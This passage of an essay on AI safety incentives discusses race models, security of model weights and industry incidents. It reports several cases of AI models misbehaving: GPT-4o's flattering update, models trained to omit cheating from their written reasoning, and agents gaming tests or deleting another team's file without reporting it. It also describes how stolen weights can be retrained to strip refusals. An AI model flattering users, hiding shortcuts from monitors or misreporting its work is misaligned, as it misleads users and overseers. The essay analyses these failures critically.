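Easy alignment corresponds to a high *μ*, because a team gains little by skipping precautions that take almost no effort. In the model, five hostile teams will be perfectly safe once *μ* reaches 5. This supports the commercial argument, though *μ* has to be higher when there are more rivals. The model is also optimistic in one respect, because it leaves out bystanders. It assumes that a disaster is the worst outcome for the winning team, so each team has a strong selfish reason to avoid one. A company that could keep most of its wealth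 after a disaster would take fewer precautions than the formula predicts.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capability makes the race more dangerous. With two hostile teams and *μ* equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50% if neither team knows anything about capability and 67% if both know everything about it. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Public rankings of AI models may therefore do some harm as well as good, since each company can use them to see how close its competitors are.

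*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a two-player race and varied the maximum risk each player faced. Their unsafe choices depended on how the race was going, not on the level of risk or their general attitude to risk. Players in a simple game aren't engineers or executives with jobs to lose, but if companies behave similarly, making the technology safer won't necessarily make a company that is behind more careful.

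### Spending safety on speed

People sometimes partly offset safety improvements by taking more risks, which economists call *risk compensation*. In an older example, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers largely made up for safer cars by driving more dangerously.

Commercial incentives can fall short even without competition. *Notes on risk compensation* describes a single AI lab that chooses how far to push capability, *C*, after other people have done an amount *S* of safety work. The lab benefits more from a more capable system, but only if there is no catastrophe. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is exp(−*C*/*S*), and the lab thinks having no AI would be as bad as a catastrophe. Its best choice is then to set *C* equal to *S*. If safety work doubles, the lab doubles capability, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe stays at 37%. If the lab would be fairly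 content without AI, safety work can even increase the risk, because it can lead the lab to build a system it would otherwise not have built.

The result changes if capability has a limit. Suppose the lab can't usefully raise *C* above 10. Until *S* reaches 10, more safety work only leads to more capability. After that, the lab has nothing to gain by taking more risks, so all further safety work reduces the danger. At an *S* of 100, the chance of survival is about 90%. This is roughly what happened with flying. A reckless pilot might save passengers only a few minutes, and further safety work has greatly reduced crashes per flight. But in NASCAR racing, going slightly faster can win the race, and studies have found that drivers offset much of the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously.

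Frontier AI seems closer to NASCAR, at least while a slightly better model can attract a lot of customers. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model of this kind of competition, built by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. It begins with a puzzle that is very close to an easy-alignment world. Researchers discover how to align many AI systems, though not all, with little loss of performance, and they tell every company how to do it. Yet a few years later, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

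In the model, each company faces a *safety-performance tradeoff*, a curve showing the best performance it can get at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk gets a more capable system and a bigger reward if it avoids a disaster. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, so a company that kept its performance the same would be safer. But because its rivals have the breakthrough too, the company has a reason to move along the new curve towards higher performance, and this competition can cancel the whole safety benefit.

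Risk does fall when companies reach a *performance boundary*, beyond which better performance is prohibitively expensive. They can't trade any more safety for speed, so any further safety improvement makes their systems safer. Companies may already be at the boundary because they were careless, or a safety breakthrough may be large enough to take them there with some of the safety gain left over. Small improvements reduce risk less reliably, because a company that was holding back out of caution has room to speed up, and the improvement may encourage it to do so.

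A breakthrough helps a careless company more than a moderately careful one, which is awkward for safety culture. But the careless company was taking greater risks to begin with, so this is no reason to want careless companies. In the model, a safety improvement can also raise total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions about how companies win.

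*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) found that cheaper computing power can increase or decrease safety, depending on whether the extra computing power improves safety or performance faster.

If alignment is easy and known techniques keep working as systems become more capable, a company that moves faster brings back the danger of misalignment only by applying those techniques badly. But a more capable model is more useful to criminals and more attractive to thieves, and better alignment techniques do little to prevent misuse or theft. A company that feels safe because its model behaves well may release it sooner and to more people, which would increase these risks.

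### How much of the benefit survives?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of a safety improvement a race would offset. In its model, three labs each decide how much of their computing power to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any lab would ruin all three, and a lab that gets ahead has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan takes the main figures from a scenario rather than data. In that scenario, labs going at full speed need 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way.

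Gan then makes safety research 25% more productive. The labs respond by raising the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66%, rather than the 63% it would reach if they kept the same speed. Across the larger improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the benefit, so in this model most of the benefit remains even in a race.

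Coordination would reduce the risk much more. If the three labs followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. They race because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, and because each wants the prize. If the prize didn't depend on speed, the risk would fall to 12%. If each lab instead counted all the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall to 33%. Competition for the prize therefore seems to matter more than the danger labs impose on each other, though Gan set the strength of that competition to make the labs race at the speed he had assumed. He also counts only the labs' losses, so even the common rule ignores harm to the public.

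A 75% chance of catastrophe, which Gan interprets as misalignment, is not an easy-alignment world. If the danger at full speed were below about 12%, the labs would go at least as fast as Gan assumed even without a prize, because they would have little reason to wait. Some of that speed would be good, since people benefit from getting better products earlier when the danger really is low, just as they benefit from driving at a reasonable speed in a safe car. Risk compensation becomes a problem when companies benefit from the speed while other people bear the remaining risk.

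*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, spreading the same resources among more firms means that a larger share goes to speed. Once the market is large enough, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect the result to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models a similar race between countries, in which the United States and China speed up while acknowledging that the result could be catastrophic.

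These models disagree somewhat about whether one careful company can slow the others down. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if a firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's main case, however, rivals don't respond at all to a small amount of restraint by one lab, and they slow only part of the way if it restrains itself a lot. In both models, a private intention to be careful isn't enough, because rivals can respond only to restraint they can see and believe.

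### What cooperation requires

Askell and colleagues call responsible AI development a *collective action problem* because companies may all prefer a safer industry, but each has a reason to cut corners if it can't rely on the others. This assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which may not be true. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business scholars think entering later is often better. If so, companies have less reason to race.

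"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate. Three are that companies trust each other, gain a lot if everyone cooperates, and lose a lot if nobody does. The other two are that a company loses little by being careful when others are not, and gains little by being careless when others are careful.

Easy alignment clearly helps with the last two conditions. If a precaution costs almost nothing, a company loses little by taking it alone, and its rivals gain little by skipping it. But easy alignment may weaken another condition, because companies that no longer fear a shared disaster have less to lose if cooperation breaks down. They may then put less effort into agreeing on security or on limits to misuse, both of which can remain expensive. Easy alignment also doesn't create trust, since a company still can't see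 what its rivals do before a release.

Some precautions put a company at a much greater disadvantage than others when its rivals don't take them. In the worked example, the company spent about $25 million less than society would want, which is too little to decide a race between companies worth hundreds of billions. People inside the company could persuade it to spend that money without any agreement with its rivals. Delaying a release by two months is much harder to justify, because competitors can use the time to take the company's customers. A strong safety culture might lead a company to accept such a delay once or twice, but it would be easier to keep doing so if its competitors had to wait too.

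## Do developers reliably apply the techniques they already have?

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger expects developers to succeed if alignment only means training away faults that testers can readily detect. He reasons that when a person can read a record of what a model did and tell whether it misbehaved, developers can score each attempted fix and keep trying until one works. This argument has little to do with anyone's character. He grants that developers could still fail, which he thinks would be "particularly embarrassing".

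Michael Dickens replied in January 2026 that developers are not up to even this challenge unless they and governments start taking the risk of extinction more seriously. He describes two ways to fail. In the first, a company aligns a model that is almost powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, then trains a bigger one. The old methods need some adjustment to work on the new model, but it evades the tests that caught its predecessor and escapes before anyone can make the changes. Dickens compares this to Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot's steam vehicle of 1769. Inventors had been building steam pumps for about seventy years without needing brakes. Cugnot built his vehicle without brakes too, and allegedly drove it into a wall.

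In the second scenario, the company knows how to align a superintelligence, but the work takes time. It skips the work because it fears a rival or because its chief executive wants power.

Alignment isn't really easy in the first story, because the known methods fail and there is no time to find others. Some of Dickens's readers objected that he had just described one way alignment could be hard, and he partly agrees. He thinks people will probably be okay if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence, and in that case his off-the-cuff estimate of the chance of extinction through misalignment falls to 10%.

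The second story could still happen because it doesn't require a technical surprise. A version of the first could too, if the company itself wastes its second chance by starting on the next model before it has fixed the last one. Hubinger mostly discusses whether developers can do the work. Dickens mostly discusses whether they will, and developers' record since 2025 offers some evidence on that question.

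### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI combined several small changes to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, each of which had looked good on its own. One change rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

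OpenAI had several chances to catch the update's sycophancy. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI also asks experienced staff to chat with each new model, and some of them said this one felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly raised sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy.

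OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because a few testers had misgivings, and it chose to launch. It describes this as a company decision, without naming who made it, and says the decision was wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called the fault a big story and had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it.

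This is good evidence for the market view. A company with 500 million weekly users withdrew a faulty product within days, without needing a regulator to order it. The fix was also about as easy as a fix can be, since the old model was still available.

But customers helped to cause the fault as well as to correct it. Their ratings pushed the model towards flattery, and their approval in the trial persuaded OpenAI to release it. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user who presses thumbs-up is judging one reply, but flattery may do harm over many. An update half as flattering might have earned the same good ratings without making the news.

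OpenAI had the technique it needed but was missing a measurement. It could have delayed the update and looked into the testers' complaint. The nuclear advisory group wanted staff who use judgement and habitually ask questions. OpenAI had some staff like this, but it gave their doubts little weight compared with the numbers. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.

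OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression and the user trials looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. After such a public embarrassment, a company that cared only about sales might have done much of this too, but it would have had less reason to act when the testers first spoke up.

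### Grok's instructions and xAI's late report

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. xAI apologised a few days later and explained that a change to code outside the language model had brought back old instructions. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. Grok answered extremist posts with extremist replies. The instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI removed them.

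xAI said it had brought the instructions back by mistake. But someone had originally written them on purpose, and they included a direction to keep Grok's replies engaging, which is a commercial aim. xAI also already knew the remedy. In May, after an employee's unauthorised change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, the company promised to review changes to Grok's instructions and to set up a team to monitor its answers around the clock. Two months later, unsuitable instructions reached the public again.

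Public anger got the posts corrected quickly, as it had with GPT-4o, but it did less to change how xAI prepared its next release. The company launched Grok 4 the day after the posts without the safety report that leading developers usually publish with a new model, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission. On 14 July, xAI announced a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million, so the controversy had not deterred at least one very large customer. xAI published a short safety report in August.

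Google was also late that year. According to Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, the company released its safety report weeks after the model, and an expert on AI governance called the report "meager" and "worrisome". By October 2026 the company was doing far more. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than ninety pages and covers outside testing, misuse and loss of control.

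A developer can write up its safety tests before a launch without a scientific breakthrough. If the report is late, either the company didn't finish the tests in time or it gave the write-up a low priority. Few customers are likely to leave over a report that arrives a month late, so timely reporting is a fairly clear example of a known precaution that companies face little commercial pressure to take.

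### Three companies make the same mistake

Current models usually write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. This is useful for safety because a model that plans to cheat often writes down the plan. It stops being useful if the developer rewards or penalises the content of the reasoning, since the model may learn to leave out the plan and cheat anyway. OpenAI had shown in experiments that this can happen, and adopted a policy against directly grading its models' reasoning.

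During training, a grader, usually another AI model, scores each of the model's attempts. A simple precaution is to let the grader see what the model did but not the reasoning it wrote to itself beforehand. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all accidentally let a grader see that reasoning.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the detailed figures from the longer safety report. During training, words related to cheating became 61% rarer in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model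 kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably taught it not to mention them.

Suppose a 26% increase in the signs of cheating means 26% more shortcuts. Then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 by the end, 46 of them silent. Silent cheating had roughly quadrupled, but a manager who looked only at the wording of the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

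The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any model it sells. But if the same thing happened in a commercial model, customers would have trouble correcting it. They would see a model that talked less about cheating, and many would think this was an improvement.

Anthropic made the mistake of letting graders see the reasoning of models that it released. For Claude Opus 4, the company had not been clear about whether it wanted to hide the reasoning from graders. A technical error later exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 in fewer than one in 10,000 training episodes, mostly near the end of training. A separate error went unnoticed for much longer and affected about 8% of episodes for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the more powerful Claude Mythos Preview.

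Preventing these errors would probably have taken little work. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* estimates that somebody could have noticed the larger one in a few hours, and that one person could have built a process to catch most such errors in a couple of weeks. It guesses, in what it calls wild speculation, that the errors happened because many teams were building training tasks in parallel, any of them could make the mistake, and nobody had the job of checking them all.

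The suggested check is to read 100 random samples of exactly what the grader saw. If 8% of all samples contain reasoning that shouldn't be there, the chance that none of those 100 do is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error occurs in one sample in 10,000, so a reader would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A better method is to have a program change only the reasoning and see whether the grader's score changes.

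A couple of weeks of one person's time is almost nothing to Anthropic. But a company that cared only about profit would have had little reason to spend even that on a check, because this fault had no obvious effect on the product and customers had practically no way to discover it.

Redwood Research is fairly generous to Anthropic, noting that the company relied little on written reasoning when it argued that its models were safe. It also thinks Anthropic takes more care over the precautions that matter most to its plans. It is more critical of Anthropic's response to the first technical error, which it says should have led the company to rework its process before the next model. An organisation that studies its near misses would have learned much more from that first error.

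Redwood Research also congratulated OpenAI on seemingly avoiding this mistake, and had heard that people there were working hard to avoid it. OpenAI then built an automated system to check its past training for the mistake, and found that graders had seen the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its published analysis found no clear damage. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry that the mistake had caused him. He still saw perhaps a 3% chance that training had taught the models not to mention dangerous goals, or had done something similarly alarming. Because developers train new models partly on the output of old ones, such a fault could also spread to later models.

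OpenAI had a clear policy and staff who cared about it, but the mistake still got through, so good intentions are evidently a poor substitute for an automatic check. But someone at OpenAI had to decide to build the check, run it on models already on sale and publish an awkward result, even though customers hadn't asked for any of this. The same is true of Google's and Anthropic's disclosures. In all three cases, people at the company found or reported a fault that customers could not have noticed.

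Some faults come from missing knowledge, and these are weaker evidence of carelessness. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had an unusually strong ability to control what its written reasoning revealed. Nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet, so Google could have run every standard test perfectly and still missed it.

### Cheating that testers can see

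Developers have done much better with cheating that shows up in the results. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes tests that the AI safety firm Gray Swan published in December 2026. The firm ran AI agents through 25 scenarios in which they could fool the scoring system, undermine the purpose of the task or cross a boundary, and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

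OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of tests. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) also reports that the two companies' newest models are far less likely to cheat. In 2025, both companies sold models that openly gamed tests or deceived people. Hubinger would predict this improvement for a fault that testers can detect. It also fits the market view, since companies that pay for coding agents suffer when the agents cheat.

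Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of the same tests, nearly eighty times as often as Astra. The two models aren't directly comparable, because Flash is Google's cheaper and faster line. Google may also not know everything OpenAI did to lower its rate, since companies keep many of their training methods secret. Even so, when one developer removes a fault from its models, other developers' models can still have it. If alignment is easy, a safe outcome may depend on the least careful developer, because the average across developers could look excellent while one company still ships a model that cheats most of the time.

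### Why a plan in stages is hard to follow

One plan, sometimes called *carefully bootstrapped alignment*, is to use each generation of models to help supervise the next. Most of the debate about it concerns whether the techniques would work. Even if they do, developers have to follow the plan for a long time, checking at each stage whether the next model is safe to run and waiting until they have good reason to think it is.

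It is hard to notice when to stop, because early signs of trouble tend to be faint and people are slow to see things that would ruin a major plan. At OpenAI, for example, a few testers said just before a launch that a model felt slightly off. Staff who have had to follow pointless security procedures in other jobs may also assume that new ones are pointless and look for ways around them.

Pausing a project is harder still, because it leaves a team of expensive researchers with nothing to do. If their manager tells them to find something useful, they may carry on making models more capable. If she tells them nothing, they may worry about being laid off and press her to restart. She may put off the awkward conversation even when she knows the right decision. Anyone who thinks the pause is silly can take their knowledge to a less careful company. A pause therefore works much better if the engineers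 agree with the reasons for it and the company has already planned what everyone will do in the meantime.

Laboratories that study dangerous germs have stricter rules than AI companies and face similar problems. Laboratory heads often argue for the lowest danger category they can, because higher categories slow research down. According to one second-hand account, trained scientists who worked with the coronavirus in pressurised suits became lax because nothing bad had happened so far. They would put off changing a filter when the suit warned them to, and stayed up all night to finish experiments.

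Easy alignment would help with some of this. If the checks take an afternoon and nearly always find no problems, pauses will be short and rare, and few people will resign over them. But after a long run of clean results, people come to expect another, and a tired engineer is more likely to skip the hundredth check than the first. If alignment is easy, skipping it will usually do no harm, which makes it easier to skip the next.

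A safety plan also competes with a company's other goals. If safety ranks seventh, it will lose whenever it conflicts with one of the first six. Outsiders find it hard to tell where safety ranks. Cheng noted in autumn 2026 that Anthropic's public safety roadmap, which sets out some of its highest-priority goals, contained no goal for alignment. This is weak evidence of neglect, because Anthropic employs many alignment researchers and the roadmap doesn't claim to be complete, but the public had no stated alignment target to hold the company to.

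Companies can organise themselves to be careful when they have enough reason to. Firms that design computer chips can lose a lot of money if they manufacture a chip with a serious bug, so many of them have one team design the chip and another, often larger, find as many important bugs as possible. Senior managers then look at the evidence and decide whether to go ahead, wait or release something more limited. Makers of self-driving cars do much the same, starting in a few areas and in good weather, and expanding as the results come in.

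Chip makers had a financial reason to set this up, because they pay when a bad chip fails after it is sold. An AI developer has a similar reason to look for bugs that would ruin a product launch. It has much less reason to pay a second team to check whether a grader can read the model's reasoning, unless people in the company already care about finding that problem.

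## Does alignment still protect anyone once a model's weights are stolen?

A finished AI model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but copying the file takes almost none. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model without the developer's permission. They can also train it further, which may undo whatever the developer did to make it behave well.

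Some safeguards run only on the developer's computers, so they don't restrict someone who has stolen the weights. Separate programs check users' requests and the model's answers, and the company can close the accounts of people who abuse the model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, have identical weights, but Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters that block more kinds of dangerous request, and it offers Mythos 5 only by invitation. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 as well.

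A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in its weights, so a thief gets that too, but further training can remove it. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions this as a drawback of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and it applies equally to stolen models. The thief can use the same training method as the developer, but reward the model for complying with harmful requests instead of refusing them.

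This retraining should take little computing power. Chen and colleagues' AI agents reduced faults in models with half-hour training runs, and runs that short can also introduce faults. Retraining a leading model would take more computing power than that, but the thief doesn't have to build the model, which takes the most. Leike's remark about how easy it would be to make an evil Claude applies to anyone who has the weights and some skill.

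A thief might not need to retrain a stolen model. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay about the models that labs use internally, lists several kinds that are riskier than the public versions. Labs keep models that researchers have deliberately taught to misbehave, models with extra hacking ability, and "helpful-only" models, which have no built-in refusals and are used for safety tests. Some of these may never go through a full risk assessment, because nobody plans to release them.

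Easy alignment makes stolen weights more useful. A government that retrains a stolen model can use the same well-known techniques to make the model serve it faithfully, whereas if alignment were hard, the government could end up with a system it couldn't rely on. An aligned model would not try to copy itself out of the company, as a misaligned one might, but easy alignment does nothing to stop people from stealing the weights.

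### How well do labs guard their weights?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, defines five levels of security by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 keeps out amateurs. Level 3 will probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest insiders, and Level 2 falls between them. Level 4 will probably stop most standard operations by the world's leading hacking powers, and Level 5 could plausibly stop most of their top-priority operations. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in a summary of the same title that there are 38 distinct ways to steal weights.

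Leading labs seem to be at about Level 3, where *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them in the first half of 2026. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews that found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below Level 3, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, summarises the same report as putting both below Level 3. The difference matters somewhat, because a lab below Level 3 may not reliably stop criminals either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that outsiders lack reliable ways to check developers' security claims, so the public can't settle the question.

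Anthropic's own description is fairly consistent with these ratings. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Most attackers are not governments, so the company could meet this goal without being highly protected against governments. It adds that it can't promise a specific level of protection against future attackers. It has adopted some measures at or near Level 4, such as letting only approved programs run on certain machines.

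Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly Level 4 security for the whole industry once AI systems can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or can dramatically speed up AI research. But Anthropic doesn't promise to reach that level alone. An earlier version of the policy committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company now argues that some of its old commitments only make sense if other companies match them.

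OpenAI's policy promises additional security for any model that reaches, or will probably reach, its highest danger category, even if the company never releases the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* praises the principle but finds the details vague or missing. Security specialists published a first draft of a standard for Level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in 2026. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, proposes a national effort to reach that level, so he presumably doesn't expect companies to manage it by themselves.

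### What has got out so far

In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. Anthropic had three lapses within about two months in 2026. In March, a misconfigured web publishing system revealed information about Claude Mythos Preview earlier than Anthropic intended. Later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April it launched Project Glasswing, which gave trusted security teams early access to Mythos Preview. On the same day, an unauthorised group reportedly reached the model through a contractor's access.

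None of these reports describes anyone taking a copy of the weights. The group that gained access to Mythos Preview was using Anthropic's systems, so Anthropic could shut it out, but it couldn't shut out someone who had a copy. The lack of reported thefts is somewhat reassuring, but a state that wanted the weights for its own use would try hard not to be noticed, while a criminal would probably try to sell them or demand a ransom. The lack of reports is therefore better evidence that criminals have failed than that states have.

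Rivals can also acquire some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In *distillation*, a company asks another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. American security agencies said in September 2026 that six firms based in China had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). To prevent this, a lab has to spot suspicious customers, because guarding the weights doesn't help.

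### What a company will pay for

A lab's weights are among the most valuable things it owns, so even a company with no interest in safety will spend a lot to protect them. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, and few of them would want its best model sold under another name. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic have recruited people from the intelligence services to keep foreign spies out. This is good evidence that labs have much of their security for commercial reasons.

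However, those incentives depend on what the thief will do with the model. *Securing AI from exfiltration* considers a hostile state that uses a stolen model for its armed forces, for surveillance and to run its economy. Such a state might never sell the model, so the lab would lose few customers.

As a made-up example, suppose that moving research onto an isolated network would reduce the chance of theft by a state from 10% to 5%, but would cost the company $1 billion by slowing its work. If the state would sell the model abroad and take $40 billion of the company's business, the reduced risk is worth $2 billion to the company, so it will build the network. If the state would use the model quietly and the company would lose only $2 billion through embarrassment, the reduced risk is worth just $100 million to the company. It won't build the network in that case, even if the state would do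 hundreds of billions of dollars of damage to other people.

Slower research is a real drawback of stronger security. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), another account of the December security reviews, warns that stronger protection could be very costly for the companies. Anthropic has been trying to measure the effect on research by building small prototypes of its main systems under extreme security, including isolated networks. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that in May the company postponed the first phase by four and a half months to work on more ordinary improvements, and that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within the next one to two years. By October it had built the prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

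A purely commercial company could have made the same choices, because ordinary security improvements also protect trade secrets. But it would be less likely to delay training its next model partly to improve security, as Anthropic did in November 2026.

Thieves can also choose which company to rob. Suppose three labs have equally capable models, and a state has an independent 10% chance of getting into each. Its chance of stealing at least one model is about 27%. If one lab makes itself completely secure, that chance only falls to 19%. The public would gain more from a moderate improvement at all three labs. This partly justifies Anthropic's reluctance to be the only lab paying for Level 4. It also means that a lab with lax habits can undo much of the protection other labs have paid for.

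### Security as a daily habit

Money can buy locks and monitoring software, but people have to use them properly. Anthropic writes in its roadmap that security depends on the weakest link, so it needs to get "a large number of small things right". Its own lapses in 2026 fit this description. One came from a wrong setting and another from a contractor's access, and preventing either doesn't require a research breakthrough.

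Limits on outgoing data, which Anthropic uses, show that security depends on both spending and habits. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If a connection can send only 10 megabits per second, copying the whole model takes more than nine days. This gives the company a good chance of catching a thief, but only if somebody investigates the unusual traffic within that time. The limit also fails if an engineer persuaded a colleague to raise it for a large file and nobody lowered it again.

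Access is similar. According to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, researchers at AI labs sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops. This is convenient, and each laptop adds only a small risk, but together they give a thief many targets. Somebody has to keep telling researchers to stop, even when a deadline is close. Monitoring staff activity can catch some of this, though as of August 2026 Anthropic's monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of its sensitive computing clusters.

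Research ideas are even harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) counts 44 ways to steal the methods and know-how that make models better, and notes that a thief can learn some of these methods from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Limits on outgoing data can't stop an employee from explaining a new training method to a friend.

Reporting security mistakes may matter most. An employee who opened a suspicious attachment, or left a laptop in a taxi, is often the first person who could warn the company. They are much more likely to speak up at once if they expect help than if they expect to lose their job. Even a company that cares only about its trade secrets has good reason to encourage prompt reporting. But its managers will be tempted to make exceptions for productive researchers, particularly when the models at risk are internal ones it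 never planned to sell.

Strict security rules can also backfire. *Closing the AI Security Gap* predicts that proposals that ignore the burden on staff will lead to more inertia. It recommends that labs survey their staff about how tighter security would affect their work, and use the answers to design the controls.

### The case for worrying less

Adrià Garriga-Alonso doesn't think data-centre security is a problem. Many break-ins exploit memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. He points out that engineers can already rebuild most standard Linux tools so that these errors can't happen. A company can also run its servers on a version of Linux written in a safer programming language, and isolate every program from the others. The serious holes that remained would probably be in a few pieces of software that many experts already inspect. If that weren't enough,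 he thinks engineers could probably make all of Linux memory-safe, which would slow ordinary processors a lot but AI chips only a little.

He may well be right about the software. But his plan does much less to protect against a contractor with too much access, a bribed employee or a thief who walks into the building, and none of the three lapses at Anthropic required a memory error. The plan also lists things that companies could do, and he describes much of it as low-hanging fruit, which means that they haven't done it yet. If security is easy in this sense, it still depends on whether a company bothers to do the work.

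Companies also have less time to fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between a flaw's discovery and a confirmed exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026, now that AI can write attacks. A company that installs security updates once a month was reasonably careful in 2022 but is badly exposed today.

A different argument is that theft is possible but doesn't change much. If a state can download a free model that is nearly as good as the stolen one, stealing gains it only a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a combined benchmark. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when its weights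 came out a month earlier, because the gap grows until the next open-weight model narrows it.

Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index. But the gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably more accurate.

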